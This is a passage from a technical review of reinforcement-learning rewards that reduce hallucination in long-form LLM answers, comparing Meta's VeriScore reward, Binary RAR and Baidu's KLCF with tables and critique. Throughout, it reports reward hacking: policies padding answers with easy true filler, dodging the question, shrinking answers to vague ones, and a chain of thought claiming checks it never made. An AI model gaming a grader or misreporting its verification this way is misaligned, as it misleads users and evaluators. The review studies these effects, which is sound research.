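
Neither the accuracy term nor the detail term depends on the question. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article whatever the user asks, which would score very well on both. They saw a milder version in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information about immigration law instead, then gave many correct facts about it. Wildes founded an immigration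 law firm in New York, so the first statement is right, but a reader would learn almost nothing else about him. VeriScore counts every correct statement about immigration law in the answer's favor.

The third term is meant to prevent this. The judge is the starting model. It receives the question, writes its own answer, then decides which of the two answers is better. Its instructions tell it not to focus on factuality or try to verify anything, since an 8-billion-parameter model working from memory would be a poor fact-checker. They also tell it not to let length influence the verdict.

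With μ = 0.1, the judge's approval adds as much reward as ten points of precision. That is enough to decide between answers of similar accuracy but not to stop every evasion. If the Wildes answer contained 30 claims, all supported, it would earn 0.97 even if the judge rejected it. A direct answer with 12 of 20 claims supported would earn only 0.67 with the judge's approval. The term can presumably still work because GRPO compares answers from the same policy at the same point in training. Early on, these answers differ only a little in how far they stray from the question, and the judge's verdict can determine which earns more before the policy has learned to evade outright.

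### Average results

Chen and colleagues tested the starting model, the model after supervised training, and two other versions, one trained with offline DPO and one with online GRPO. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, compared the answers with the starting model's.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
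| After supervised training | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The GRPO model's hallucination rate was 31.9%, down from 55.0%. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, a drop about twice as large as the increase in supported claims. In the RLFH study, Llama's improvement on biographies shrank by more than half when all claims were pooled. Here, most of the improvement remains after pooling. The pooled share of supported claims, calculated from the average counts, rises from 52% to 73%, though the verifier still fails to confirm more than one claim in four.

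Nearly half of the gain in precision came from the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning began. That stage also cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. Reinforcement learning then added 12 points of precision and raised the number of supported claims above its original level. Both the thinking and the answers got much longer early in reinforcement learning and then leveled off.

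GPT-4o judged the new answers slightly better overall, giving them a win rate of 54.4%, but it favored the old ones on Factory. It had also favored R1 and QwQ despite their errors, so the win rate mainly shows that the answers had not become less useful in ways that GPT-4o detects.

DPO reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. To build the training pairs for DPO, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and chose the pair with the widest gap in precision, which had to exceed ten points. They also required the two lengths to differ by at most about 10%, because more accurate answers tend to be shorter and DPO would otherwise have trained the model to write less. About 3,700 pairs met these conditions. The selection did not consider whether an answer addressed the question, so the table compares two rewards as well as two algorithms.

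### What each term of the reward does

To separate the effects, Chen and colleagues trained the policy with five versions of the reward.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
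| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model was trained for precision and relevance, with the detail term switched off. Amatya and colleagues note that Meta's released code has the same setting. The gain in detail that the paper reports therefore came without a direct reward for detail.

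Rewarding precision alone produced the whole gain in accuracy and also raised the number of supported claims. The rise in claims is surprising, because Chen and colleagues warn that a policy trained only for factuality learns to write much shorter and less detailed answers. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, as may the low starting point of 17.5 supported claims per answer after the supervised stage. But GPT-4o preferred these answers only 43.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the researchers wanted, and suggest that some of the added facts had little to do with the question.

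Adding the detail term with a weight of 0.01 raised precision to 74.5% and lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Precision rose even though a policy rewarded for quantity would be expected to run out of facts it knows well and become less accurate. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the policy had added general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. Such statements are easy to get right and to confirm with a web search, so they raise both the number and the share of supported claims. The counts are consistent with this explanation, as the answers had 8.3 more supported claims than those of the precision-only model and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. If the policy simply added these claims to the ones it already made, about 95% of the new claims were supported, compared with 75% of the claims in the precision-only answers.

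The detail term itself is very unlikely to have caused this change. At λ = 0.01, the 8.3 extra supported claims add about 0.002 to the reward through that term, while the same answers gain about 0.04 through the precision term, based on the average counts. Filler therefore raised the precision-only reward too, and the policy trained on that reward seems only to have discovered less of it. The paper gives one set of figures for each version of the reward, so chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

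Replacing the detail term with the judge's verdict raised the win rate to 54.4%, 11 points above the precision-only model, with precision 1.6 points lower and one fewer supported claim per answer. The judge may have discouraged some of the easy filler, which would make the remaining claims harder on average, so these small losses do not necessarily reflect less knowledge or more guessing.

The last two versions use all three terms. With λ = 0.01, the policy gave 13% more supported claims than the main model, but precision and the win rate fell slightly. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable alternative for users who want more detail and do not mind some related information they did not ask for. With λ = 0.1, supported claims reached 44.2, 88% more than the starting model, but the win rate fell to 45.7% because the incentive to add filler had become too strong for the judge's term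 to offset.

The precision-only version is also fairer to compare with DPO, since neither had a relevance signal. It beat DPO by about two points of precision, 4.3 supported claims and 5.7 points of win rate. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 10.9 more points. By this estimate, about a third of the main model's lead over DPO in helpfulness comes from training online and two thirds from the judge's relevance signal. This split is rough, because the online reward also slightly favors longer answers, while the DPO pairs were matched for length.

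This reward has since become a standard point of comparison. *Only Say What You Know*, for example, uses it as one of two reinforcement-learning baselines.

### Two answers about Bellevue Hospital

The paper prints two answers to a question about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, one from the starting model and one from the main trained model. The starting model's answer is full of exact details, many of them invented. It names John Watts as the founder and April 26, 1738 as the founding date. It also gives a figure of over 170,000 emergency visits a year and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists.

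The trained model's answer doesn't name a founder or list notable people. It still describes the emergency department as one of the busiest in the city, but without the falsely precise visitor numbers. In their summary for general readers, Chen and colleagues similarly say that the model learns to refrain from unsupported claims. The new answer also adds details, including the street address and a mention of insulin coma therapy, an early treatment for schizophrenia.

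Chen and colleagues list the founding year among the details that the trained model suppressed, but the model's answer twice gives 1736 as the year the hospital began as an almshouse. The model replaced a wrong date instead of leaving it out. The paper also credits the answer with recalling the first use of insulin coma therapy in history, but the answer says only that Bellevue made significant contributions to such treatments.

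Some of the trained answer consists of statements that are hard to get wrong. It mentions the hospital's rich history and wide range of specialties, and it gives the address twice. This padding is much milder than in the Wildes answer, and everything in the answer concerns the hospital. Still, it suggests that the relevance term reduced padding without eliminating it.

The model seems to recite facts in its chain of thought more than it checks them. It writes that it will verify the hospital's history, then gives the year in the next sentence. It then calls the address correct because it has verified it before, though it had no way to do so. Chen and colleagues used a larger Llama model to label the strategies in about 3,900 chains of thought, and many of the labels were summarizing, explaining, defining or comparing. Chains of thought in a dataset of mostly mathematics and coding problems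 had relied more on self-verification and backtracking. The labeling model also rated how helpful each chain was, but it gave almost all of them nine out of ten, so the researchers left the ratings out of their main results.

Writing out facts before answering may still help a model recall them or identify those it is uncertain about. Chen and colleagues report no model trained with the same reward to answer directly, so their experiments cannot show how much of the gain comes from thinking and how much from the reward.

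### How much the scores can be trusted

No human annotators checked the claims in this study, and both the training reward and the final scores come from VeriScore. To reduce the risk that the policy would raise its scores by exploiting the grader's errors, Chen and colleagues used different models for training and final evaluation. Llama-3.3-70B extracted and judged the claims during training, while the final evaluation used the two smaller models that VeriScore's designers had trained for these tasks. A habit that exploits only the larger model's errors would not have raised the final scores. But both versions define a claim the same way, rely on Google Search results and don't check relevance, so a habit that exploits any of these would raise both the reward and the final scores. For instance, a policy could come to favor facts that many web pages repeat over equally true ones that are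 harder to find.

Amatya and colleagues, who could not reproduce the gains with about a tenth of the training steps, also audited the verifier. Two of them independently labeled 300 claims from their own models' answers. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Meta's starting model had twice as many rejected claims as the trained one, so correcting for these errors would raise its score more. If the same error rates held for both of Meta's models, training would have raised the pooled share of supported claims from about 67% to 80%, a gain of 13 points instead of 21, and the number of supported claims per answer from about 31 to only 32. The error rates may well differ between the two models, particularly if training favored claims that are easy to confirm, and 300 claims from other models are too few to determine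 the size of the correction.

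## An all-or-nothing reward for error-free answers

Meta's reward gives partial credit, so a policy can raise its score by surrounding its errors with easy true statements. In October 2025, two months after Meta's study first appeared, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Carnegie Mellon University removed partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their reward, Binary RAR ("binary retrieval-augmented reward"), gives an answer 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. A mostly correct answer with one contradicted claim therefore scores the same as a mostly false one, which is why earlier researchers had started counting claims.

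### One verdict on the whole answer

Binary RAR's verifier, Qwen3-32B, is a larger model from the same family as the policies. It reads the prompt, the complete answer and the retrieved passages in one pass and looks for contradictions, without splitting the answer into claims. Its instructions list wrong dates, figures, names, places, causes and sequences of events as errors. Omissions and added information that the passages do not mention do not count as errors.

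Binary RAR therefore penalizes an unsupported claim only if a retrieved passage contradicts it. This is much more lenient than VeriScore, because evidence fails to confirm a claim far more often than it contradicts one. A plain "I don't know" passes, as does an invented detail about an obscure person if no retrieved passage covers it.

The group collected the evidence before training. It took prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that Meta's team had also tried, and used GPT-4.1 to select those whose recorded answers contain checkable facts. It then searched Google with each recorded answer, downloaded up to ten web pages, and dropped prompts that yielded fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages from the stored pages that best match the policy's new answer. Each passage has up to 512 tokens, so the verifier gets much more text than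 VeriScore's search snippets provide. With four copies of the verifier on eight H100 GPUs, this process handles answers two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

Chen, Asai and colleagues chose the stored pages to match an older answer by a different model, so the pages may not cover new claims in the policy's answer. Any claim they don't cover passes unchecked. The group accepts that the pages will miss some information, but expects them to expose the contradictions in most incorrect answers.

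### Learning from passes and failures

The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares their rewards. If two of the eight pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If six pass, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. The all-or-nothing reward avoids the trivial score differences that GRPO can magnify under a precision reward, but one mistaken verdict can flip an answer's entire reward.

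With long answers, there is also a risk that all eight will fail. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support a statement, describes the general problem that a model stops learning from a binary reward when a task has several parts and it rarely gets them all right at once. A rough calculation suggests that Binary RAR probably avoids this by tolerating unconfirmed claims. Suppose that each claim has a 55% chance of being supported and a 3% chance of being contradicted, roughly the shares that Song and colleagues' annotators found, and that claims are independent. If every claim had to be supported, an answer with ten claims would pass only 0.25% of the time, and only about 2% of groups of eight would contain a passing answer. Requiring only that no claim be contradicted would raise the answer's chance of passing to 74%.

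The same arithmetic favors short answers. If each claim carries a 3% risk of error, an answer with 30 claims passes only 40% of the time, compared with 74% for one with ten. Adding a claim can never raise the reward, even if the claim is true, and a false claim may forfeit the whole reward. Binary RAR therefore gives no extra reward for either filler or useful detail. The KL penalty is the only part of the training objective that favors full answers like the starting model's.

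### Long-form results on two Qwen models

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and compared Binary RAR with four other methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the most precise of eight answers to each prompt.
- DPO on pairs of answers, chosen by precision and matched for length much as in Meta's study.
- Online reinforcement learning in which a judge model rates the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10.
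- Online reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward. Qwen3-32B extracts the claims and checks them against the stored pages, and the reward is the share it finds supported. This is the group's own version of Meta's method and leaves out the relevance term.

They tested the models on Biography and WildHallucinations. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each one against passages about the subject. Unlike the training reward, this test counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination. Because the test uses a different standard and different models, a policy that only exploited the training verifier's quirks would be unlikely to score well. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

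| Training | 8B, Biography | 8B, Wild-Hallucinations | 8B, average | 4B, Biography | 4B, Wild-Hallucinations | 4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 81.9 | 50.5 | 66.2 |
| SFT | 75.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 78.9 | 48.7 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 73.4 | 43.9 | 58.7 |
| Judge reward | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 82.6 | 53.7 | 68.1 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 61.1 | 32.6 | 46.9 |
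| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 46.5 | 28.9 | 37.7 |

Binary RAR had the lowest hallucination rate in every column. On the 8B model, its average lead over the VeriScore reward was only about three points, and nearly all of it came from biographies. On WildHallucinations, the two rewards were 0.3 points apart. The gap was wider on the 4B model, at 9 points on average and almost 15 on biographies. The 4B model started less accurate than the 8B model but ended with about the same hallucination rate.

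The two rewards did not get equal amounts of training. Most runs lasted about 2,000 steps, but the group stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 under its rule of ending a run when the model lost more than 10% on any of ten benchmarks of general ability. A longer VeriScore run might have reduced hallucinations further but weakened other abilities more. The comparison is therefore a fair practical test of how much each reward can improve accuracy before a model's other abilities suffer, but it does not show which reward improves accuracy faster.

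Rewarding overall quality made both models hallucinate slightly more. In one of the paper's examples, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

DPO did much worse here than in Meta's study, where it almost matched online training in precision. Chen, Asai and colleagues blame the training data, which contain errors even in the preferred answers and do not change as the model improves. Meta's DPO pairs had the same limitations, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Meta's team had first taught its model to list and recheck facts before answering, which may have produced better answers for the DPO pairs.

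### Fewer claims, but as many correct ones

Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6. Correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6 per biography, while incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The correct share of all claims pooled across biographies rose from 29% to 63%, so the gain does not depend on a few biographies with very few claims, as it may have in the RLFH study.

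Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the model filters out claims it is unsure of, but the averages would look similar if it had instead learned to decline whole biographies. For example, if the starting model wrote 30 claims about each person, and almost all its claims about the more obscure half were false, declining that half and changing nothing else would cut the average to 15 claims with hardly any loss of correct ones. The group reports that the trained model admits uncertainty about particular people as well as particular facts, so both behaviors probably contribute. Either is better for a reader than an invented biography, but only filtering within an answer would help with subjects the model partly knows.

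The group measured the quality of ordinary chat answers with AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. In both, a judge model compares each answer with another model's, so an untrained model won't necessarily score 50%. The AlpacaEval scores below are adjusted for length because judges tend to favor longer answers, and the ArenaHard scores are adjusted for style.

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
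|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| ArenaHard | Qwen3-8B | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| ArenaHard | Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

Binary RAR changed each of the four scores by at most about a point. The 8B model's answers became shorter, but its AlpacaEval win rate without the length adjustment barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%. Scores on reasoning and coding tests also hardly changed, and on short questions the trained models said "I don't know" more often.

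The VeriScore reward lowered the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, but the 4B model's by only 3.3. On the 8B model, Binary RAR reduced hallucinations about as much as the VeriScore reward did, but hurt chat quality far less. On the 4B model, Binary RAR had a smaller advantage in chat quality and a larger one in reducing hallucinations.

The damage to the 8B model resembles the drop in win rate that Meta's team saw when it rewarded precision without relevance. Chen, Asai and colleagues also report that the VeriScore model wrote more general, superficial answers, while the Binary RAR model gave structured and detailed ones. Because the VeriScore baseline lacked the relevance term, the experiment does not show that Binary RAR preserves chat quality better than Meta's main reward would. Including that term might have prevented only part of the damage. Amatya and colleagues found that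 the relevance term contributed little to Meta's reward in their own runs, and that the reward still rose with the number of filler claims.

### Short answers under a weak KL penalty

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward inherently resists reward hacking because it gives no partial credit for changes in style. The version accepted at ICML 2026, also titled *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, goes further in its summary for general readers, which says that models cannot cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers.

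The group's own test of the KL penalty contradicts this. With the penalty's weight β at 0.001, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers that contained few errors, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented the problem.

The 2025 paper does not name the model used in this test. The main 8B model was trained with β = 0.001, the value that proved too low in the test, and the 4B model with 0.003. Since the 8B model kept its AlpacaEval score at 0.001, the test most likely used the 4B model. If so, a penalty that works for one model can be too weak for another in the same family, and a threefold change in β can make the difference between a useful model and one that writes very little. Anyone applying the method to a new model would have to find a suitable value by trial and error, monitoring the length of the answers as well as the reward.

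The 2026 version offers a theoretical argument for the method: training makes answers with errors less likely but preserves the distribution of error-free answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives this property for binary rewards in general. The policy that would maximize the training objective gives each answer y a probability

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

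where p_start is the starting model's probability and r is the reward, 0 or 1. All passing answers are multiplied by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to each other stay the same. As β approaches zero, the result approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which behaves as if the starting model wrote answer after answer until one passed.

Even this ideal policy would write shorter answers, because short answers pass more often. Suppose the starting model writes ten-claim and 30-claim answers equally often, again with a 3% risk of error per claim. About 65% of the answers that pass the filter would be short. Filtering also favors vague statements, because they are harder to contradict than precise ones.

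The formula also doesn't explain what the group observed. At β = 0.003, it favors a passing answer over a failing one by a factor of e³³³, a number with 145 digits. With a preference that strong, both values of β should lead to practically the same policy, yet one produced full answers and the other very short ones.

One reason, Dymetman suggests, is that a real network usually cannot reproduce the filtered model exactly. Training therefore has to choose among imperfect approximations, and when the penalty is weak, that choice depends almost entirely on the pass rate. In a toy example with five possible outputs, three of which pass, one candidate policy passes 93% of the time and spreads its probability over the three much as the starting model does. Another passes 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. If the penalty is weak enough, the second policy scores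 higher on the training objective. The example does not involve factuality, but a short, safe reply is an obvious candidate for the single output a policy could come to favor.

Binary RAR removes the incentive to pad answers, which was the main fault of Meta's reward. It does not by itself discourage short or vague answers, so these experiments relied on the KL penalty for that.

### Three alternative rewards

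Unlike VeriScore, Binary RAR gives no partial credit, penalizes contradictions instead of missing support, and judges the whole answer at once. To find out which of these features matter, Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three rewards that each have only some of them.

| Reward | What the verifier judges | Score | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary VeriScore | Separate claims | 1 or 0, with the threshold at 50% of claims supported | Answers of lower quality, because the reward still depended on style |
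| Conflict-only VeriScore | Separate claims | Share of claims not contradicted | Correct but less relevant statements |
| Rating-based RAR | The whole answer | Rating from 0 to 10 | Styles of writing that the verifier rates highly |

The conflict-only reward is the clearest example of how partial credit encourages padding. An answer with one contradicted claim out of ten scores 0.90. If the policy adds ten safe statements and leaves the error in place, the score rises to 0.95. Under Binary RAR, both answers score zero, and the policy can raise the score only by removing or correcting the error.

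The group concludes that the method works because it combines a verdict on the whole answer with a binary score. The evidence is stronger for the binary score than for judging the answer as a whole. Binary VeriScore judges claims separately, but it is also much more lenient than Binary RAR, giving full marks to an answer with almost half of its claims unsupported. A more direct comparison would use a reward that checks each claim separately and gives 1 only if the evidence contradicts none of them. None of the three alternatives does this, so the benefit of judging the answer as a whole may be mainly speed.

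### The same rewards in another team's hands

In May 2026, researchers at Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia used both rewards as baselines for their method in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained five models. Their version of the VeriScore reward included Meta's detail and relevance terms. The table shows VeriScore precision in percent, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
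|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

Neither reward changed precision by more than about two and a half points. Binary RAR's largest gain was on Qwen3-8B. Nearly half of that gain came from the Factory benchmark, where the model also became less informative, with recall falling from 83% to 73%. On biographies, the same model's precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas in the original study it rose from 23.8% to 54.2%.

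Differences in training are a more likely cause of the conflicting results than the studies' different graders, which alone are unlikely to turn a gain of 30 points into a small loss. The second team trained its own method on questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. If it trained the baselines on the same questions, those models may have had little practice in recognizing obscure people. A team also has less reason to tune a baseline than its own method, and Binary RAR is sensitive to at least one setting, the KL penalty.

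Recall on the two Llama models rose by 10 to 13 points under both rewards, so Binary RAR did not make their answers less informative. Binary RAR probably did not cause the rise, because it gives no credit for detail. The rise may have come from a preparatory stage that taught the Llama models to reason before answering.

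## Baidu's reward without web search, tested at three model sizes

Binary RAR doesn't reward a policy for saying more, and it needs web pages to check each answer against. In September 2025, shortly before Binary RAR appeared, Li and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published a reward that gives credit for completeness and requires no lookups during training. They call the method KLCF (Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework). The results below come from the paper's 2026 revision. They assume that a model learns its facts in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, and that later training teaches it how to express them. KLCF is meant to make the policy state more of the facts it learned in pretraining and make fewer claims that go beyond them.

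### Checking the facts once, before training

The preparation starts with a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Given ten sample questions and answers in its prompt, it writes eight answers to each training question. A claim extractor lists the claims in these answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then compares each claim with ten documents from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or undecided. For the 14-billion-parameter base model, this produced nearly 700,000 labels, of which about 80% were "supported" and 4% "refuted".

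Li and colleagues use these labels twice. One use is to build a checklist for each question from the supported claims, after a language model removes duplicates and anything not essential to the question. For the 14B model, this reduces an average of 38 supported claims per question to 11.

The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a truthfulness model, which estimates from memory the probability that a single claim is true. This model is a fine-tuned copy of the base model, so it is as large as the policy, although the paper calls its reward models lightweight. On test sets with equal numbers of true and false claims, it was right 82% to 83% of the time, depending on model size. The base models had already reached 78% to 82% with a few examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning added little.

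This is close to the "conservative" reward model of Kang and colleagues, which was also trained on the policy's own claims and judged them without retrieving evidence. Li and colleagues trained theirs on two supported claims for every refuted one, although the 14B base model had produced about 21 to one. That probably makes the reward model overestimate how often claims are false, which was the safer kind of error in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

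About 8,000 of the training questions come from ELI5, the Reddit forum. The team generated another 4,300 with the method used to create LongFact and 2,200 with the method used to create LongWiki. None of these questions appear in the tests, but they resemble the LongFact and LongWiki test questions more closely than those in the biographies and Factory.

### Recall, precision and truthfulness

During training, the policy writes eight answers to each question. A 14B model compares each answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With C, X and M as the three counts, the first two parts of the reward are

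$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+X+M} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+X}$$

This is a truer form of recall than the one in F1@K, because it measures coverage of particular facts instead of progress toward an arbitrary number. The precision term covers only facts on the checklist. For everything else there is the truthfulness reward, the average of the truthfulness model's estimates over all n claims in the answer:

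$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(\text{claim } j \text{ is true})$$

The main version of the reward adds recall, precision and the average estimate for the answer's claims, with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. For example, if an answer matches 7 of 11 checklist items, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 7/11, or 0.64, and its precision is 7/8, or 0.88. If its 40 claims have an average estimate of 0.9, the total reward is 0.83.

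Under these weights, important and incidental facts affect the reward very differently. Adding one of the three omitted checklist facts to this answer raises the expected reward if the policy has more than a roughly 56% chance of getting it right, assuming the truthfulness model's estimate matches that chance. Adding a claim outside the checklist raises the reward only if the claim's estimate is above the current average of 90%. A truism with an estimate of 99% adds only about 0.001, while a correct checklist fact adds more than 20 times as much.

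None of this requires a search. The checklist has already been checked against Wikipedia, so the 14B model only has to compare two texts, and the truthfulness model uses only what it learned in training. Li and colleagues describe the reward as free of external knowledge. That is accurate for the training loop but not for the method as a whole, because Wikipedia was used to determine both the checklists and the truthfulness model's labels.

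The main benefit is speed. A training step takes 212 seconds on 16 H100 GPUs, compared with 1,141 seconds when FActScore supplies the reward. The preparation takes about 20 hours on four GPUs, and the faster training makes up that time after about 80 steps. Two passes through the 14B model's 13,230 questions, at 64 per step, take about a day instead of more than five days.

Three smaller terms cover format, length and general quality. An answer in the wrong format loses 1 point. Answers longer than 850 tokens incur a penalty that grows to 1 point at 2,048 tokens. A small preference model rates general quality, and its score has a weight of 0.1. This score replaces the KL penalty, which Li and colleagues consider inapplicable when training starts from a base model.

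### Results when training starts from the base model

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes. The table compares each trained model with its base model, which was given ten examples in the prompt. Recall on LongFact uses K = 64.

| Size | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | Factory precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36.6% → 55.0% | 0.522 → 0.724 | 0.600 → 0.675 | 0.267 → 0.301 |
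| 14B | 46.8% → 61.2% | 0.614 → 0.776 | 0.685 → 0.704 | 0.302 → 0.350 |
| 32B | 40.0% → 59.3% | 0.531 → 0.784 | 0.691 → 0.747 | 0.318 → 0.434 |

Recall and precision both rose at every model size on LongFact, LongWiki and Factory. The gains in FActScore had no simple relationship to model size. On biographies, the 32B model started and finished below the 14B model.

The same Qwen model labeled the training claims and graded the final answers, using the same copy of Wikipedia for both except on LongWiki. If the grader systematically accepts some kind of false claim, the policy could have learned to make such claims and then received credit for them in the test.

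The 14-point gain in FActScore is little evidence of what KLCF would add to a finished model, because it was measured from a raw base model, which nobody uses as a chatbot. Ordinary instruction training may improve factuality scores by itself. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the 14B model, without any KLCF training, has a FActScore of 61.1%, almost exactly what KLCF reached from the base model. It is also more precise than the KLCF model on LongFact (0.788 against 0.704) and Factory (0.388 against 0.350). KLCF's clear advantage is in recall, where it scores 0.776 against 0.412 on LongFact.

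### Training an instruction-tuned model

Li and colleagues also applied KLCF to that instruction-tuned 14B model, which answers without writing out its thinking first. They brought back the KL penalty and removed the format and general-quality terms.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| LongFact recall | 0.412 | 0.686 |
| LongFact precision | 0.788 | 0.808 |
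| Factory recall | 0.193 | 0.290 |
| Factory precision | 0.388 | 0.398 |

FActScore rose by 3.9 points and precision on the other two benchmarks by two points or less, but LongFact recall rose by two thirds. If few answers exceed the cap of 64, supported claims per LongFact answer rose from about 26 to 44, and unsupported ones from about 7 to 10. Adding 18 supported claims for three unsupported ones is a good trade, and better than the small change in precision suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's precision falls as its answers get longer, on descriptions of objects and events as well as on biographies, so a model must improve somewhat to keep its precision steady in a much longer answer.

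The value of the extra claims is less clear. The paper prints the answers to "Who is lawyer Amal Clooney?" from before and after training. The untrained model gets her date of birth, Oxford college and American law school wrong (April 18, 1978, St Edmund Hall and Columbia). The trained model gets all three right (February 3, St Hugh's College and New York University). It then continues through eight numbered headings, with statements such as "she often speaks at international forums" and "she works with international legal bodies". VeriScore counts such claims even though they are easy to support and tell the reader little. Amatya and colleagues, who did not test KLCF, found that removing irrelevant claims lowered the precision of other trained models by 4 to 15 points.

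### Comparison with a FActScore reward

To compare KLCF's reward directly with an ordinary verifier, FActScore, Li and colleagues trained four versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They used each reward once offline with DPO and once online with GRPO. The win rates come from GPT-4.1's comparisons of each version's answers with the starting model's.

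| Training | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 0.403 | 0.760 | – | – |
| DPO, FActScore reward | 53.0% | 0.407 | 0.765 | 47.2% | 44.4% |
| DPO, KLCF reward | 54.9% | 0.432 | 0.779 | 56.9% | 52.4% |
| GRPO, FActScore reward | 57.6% | 0.406 | 0.780 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| GRPO, KLCF reward | 55.7% | 0.668 | 0.783 | 79.3% | 66.5% |

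Online training with the FActScore reward gave the highest FActScore, as expected when training on the test metric, but GPT-4.1 preferred the original LongFact answers about 70% of the time. The average number of supported claims on LongFact hardly changed, so a loss of facts does not explain the preference there. The new answers may have contained blander or less relevant facts. Meta's precision-only reward had a similar effect.

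KLCF's FActScore was about two points lower, with much higher recall and the same precision on LongFact. On LongWiki, the FActScore reward was more precise (0.647 against 0.597) and KLCF covered more (0.663 against 0.472). The experiment changes two things at once, however. KLCF replaces Wikipedia with a model's memory as the judge of claims, and it also adds a reward for coverage that the FActScore baseline lacks. The gap in recall most likely comes from the coverage reward, so it is not evidence that judging from memory works better. (A baseline that rewarded only the model's own confidence reached 52.7%.)

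KLCF's reward also needed online training to raise recall much. It raised recall on LongFact by only 0.03 with DPO, compared with 0.27 with GRPO. DPO used answers that the untrained models had already written, and if all eight answers leave out most of the checklist, even the best one is a poor example of completeness.

### What happens when the weights change

Li and colleagues trained the 14B base model with six sets of weights. The table lists them in order of the weight on truthfulness.

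| Recall weight | Precision weight | Truthfulness weight | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 55.7% | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 57.5% | 0.692 | 0.512 | 95.4% | 70.3% |
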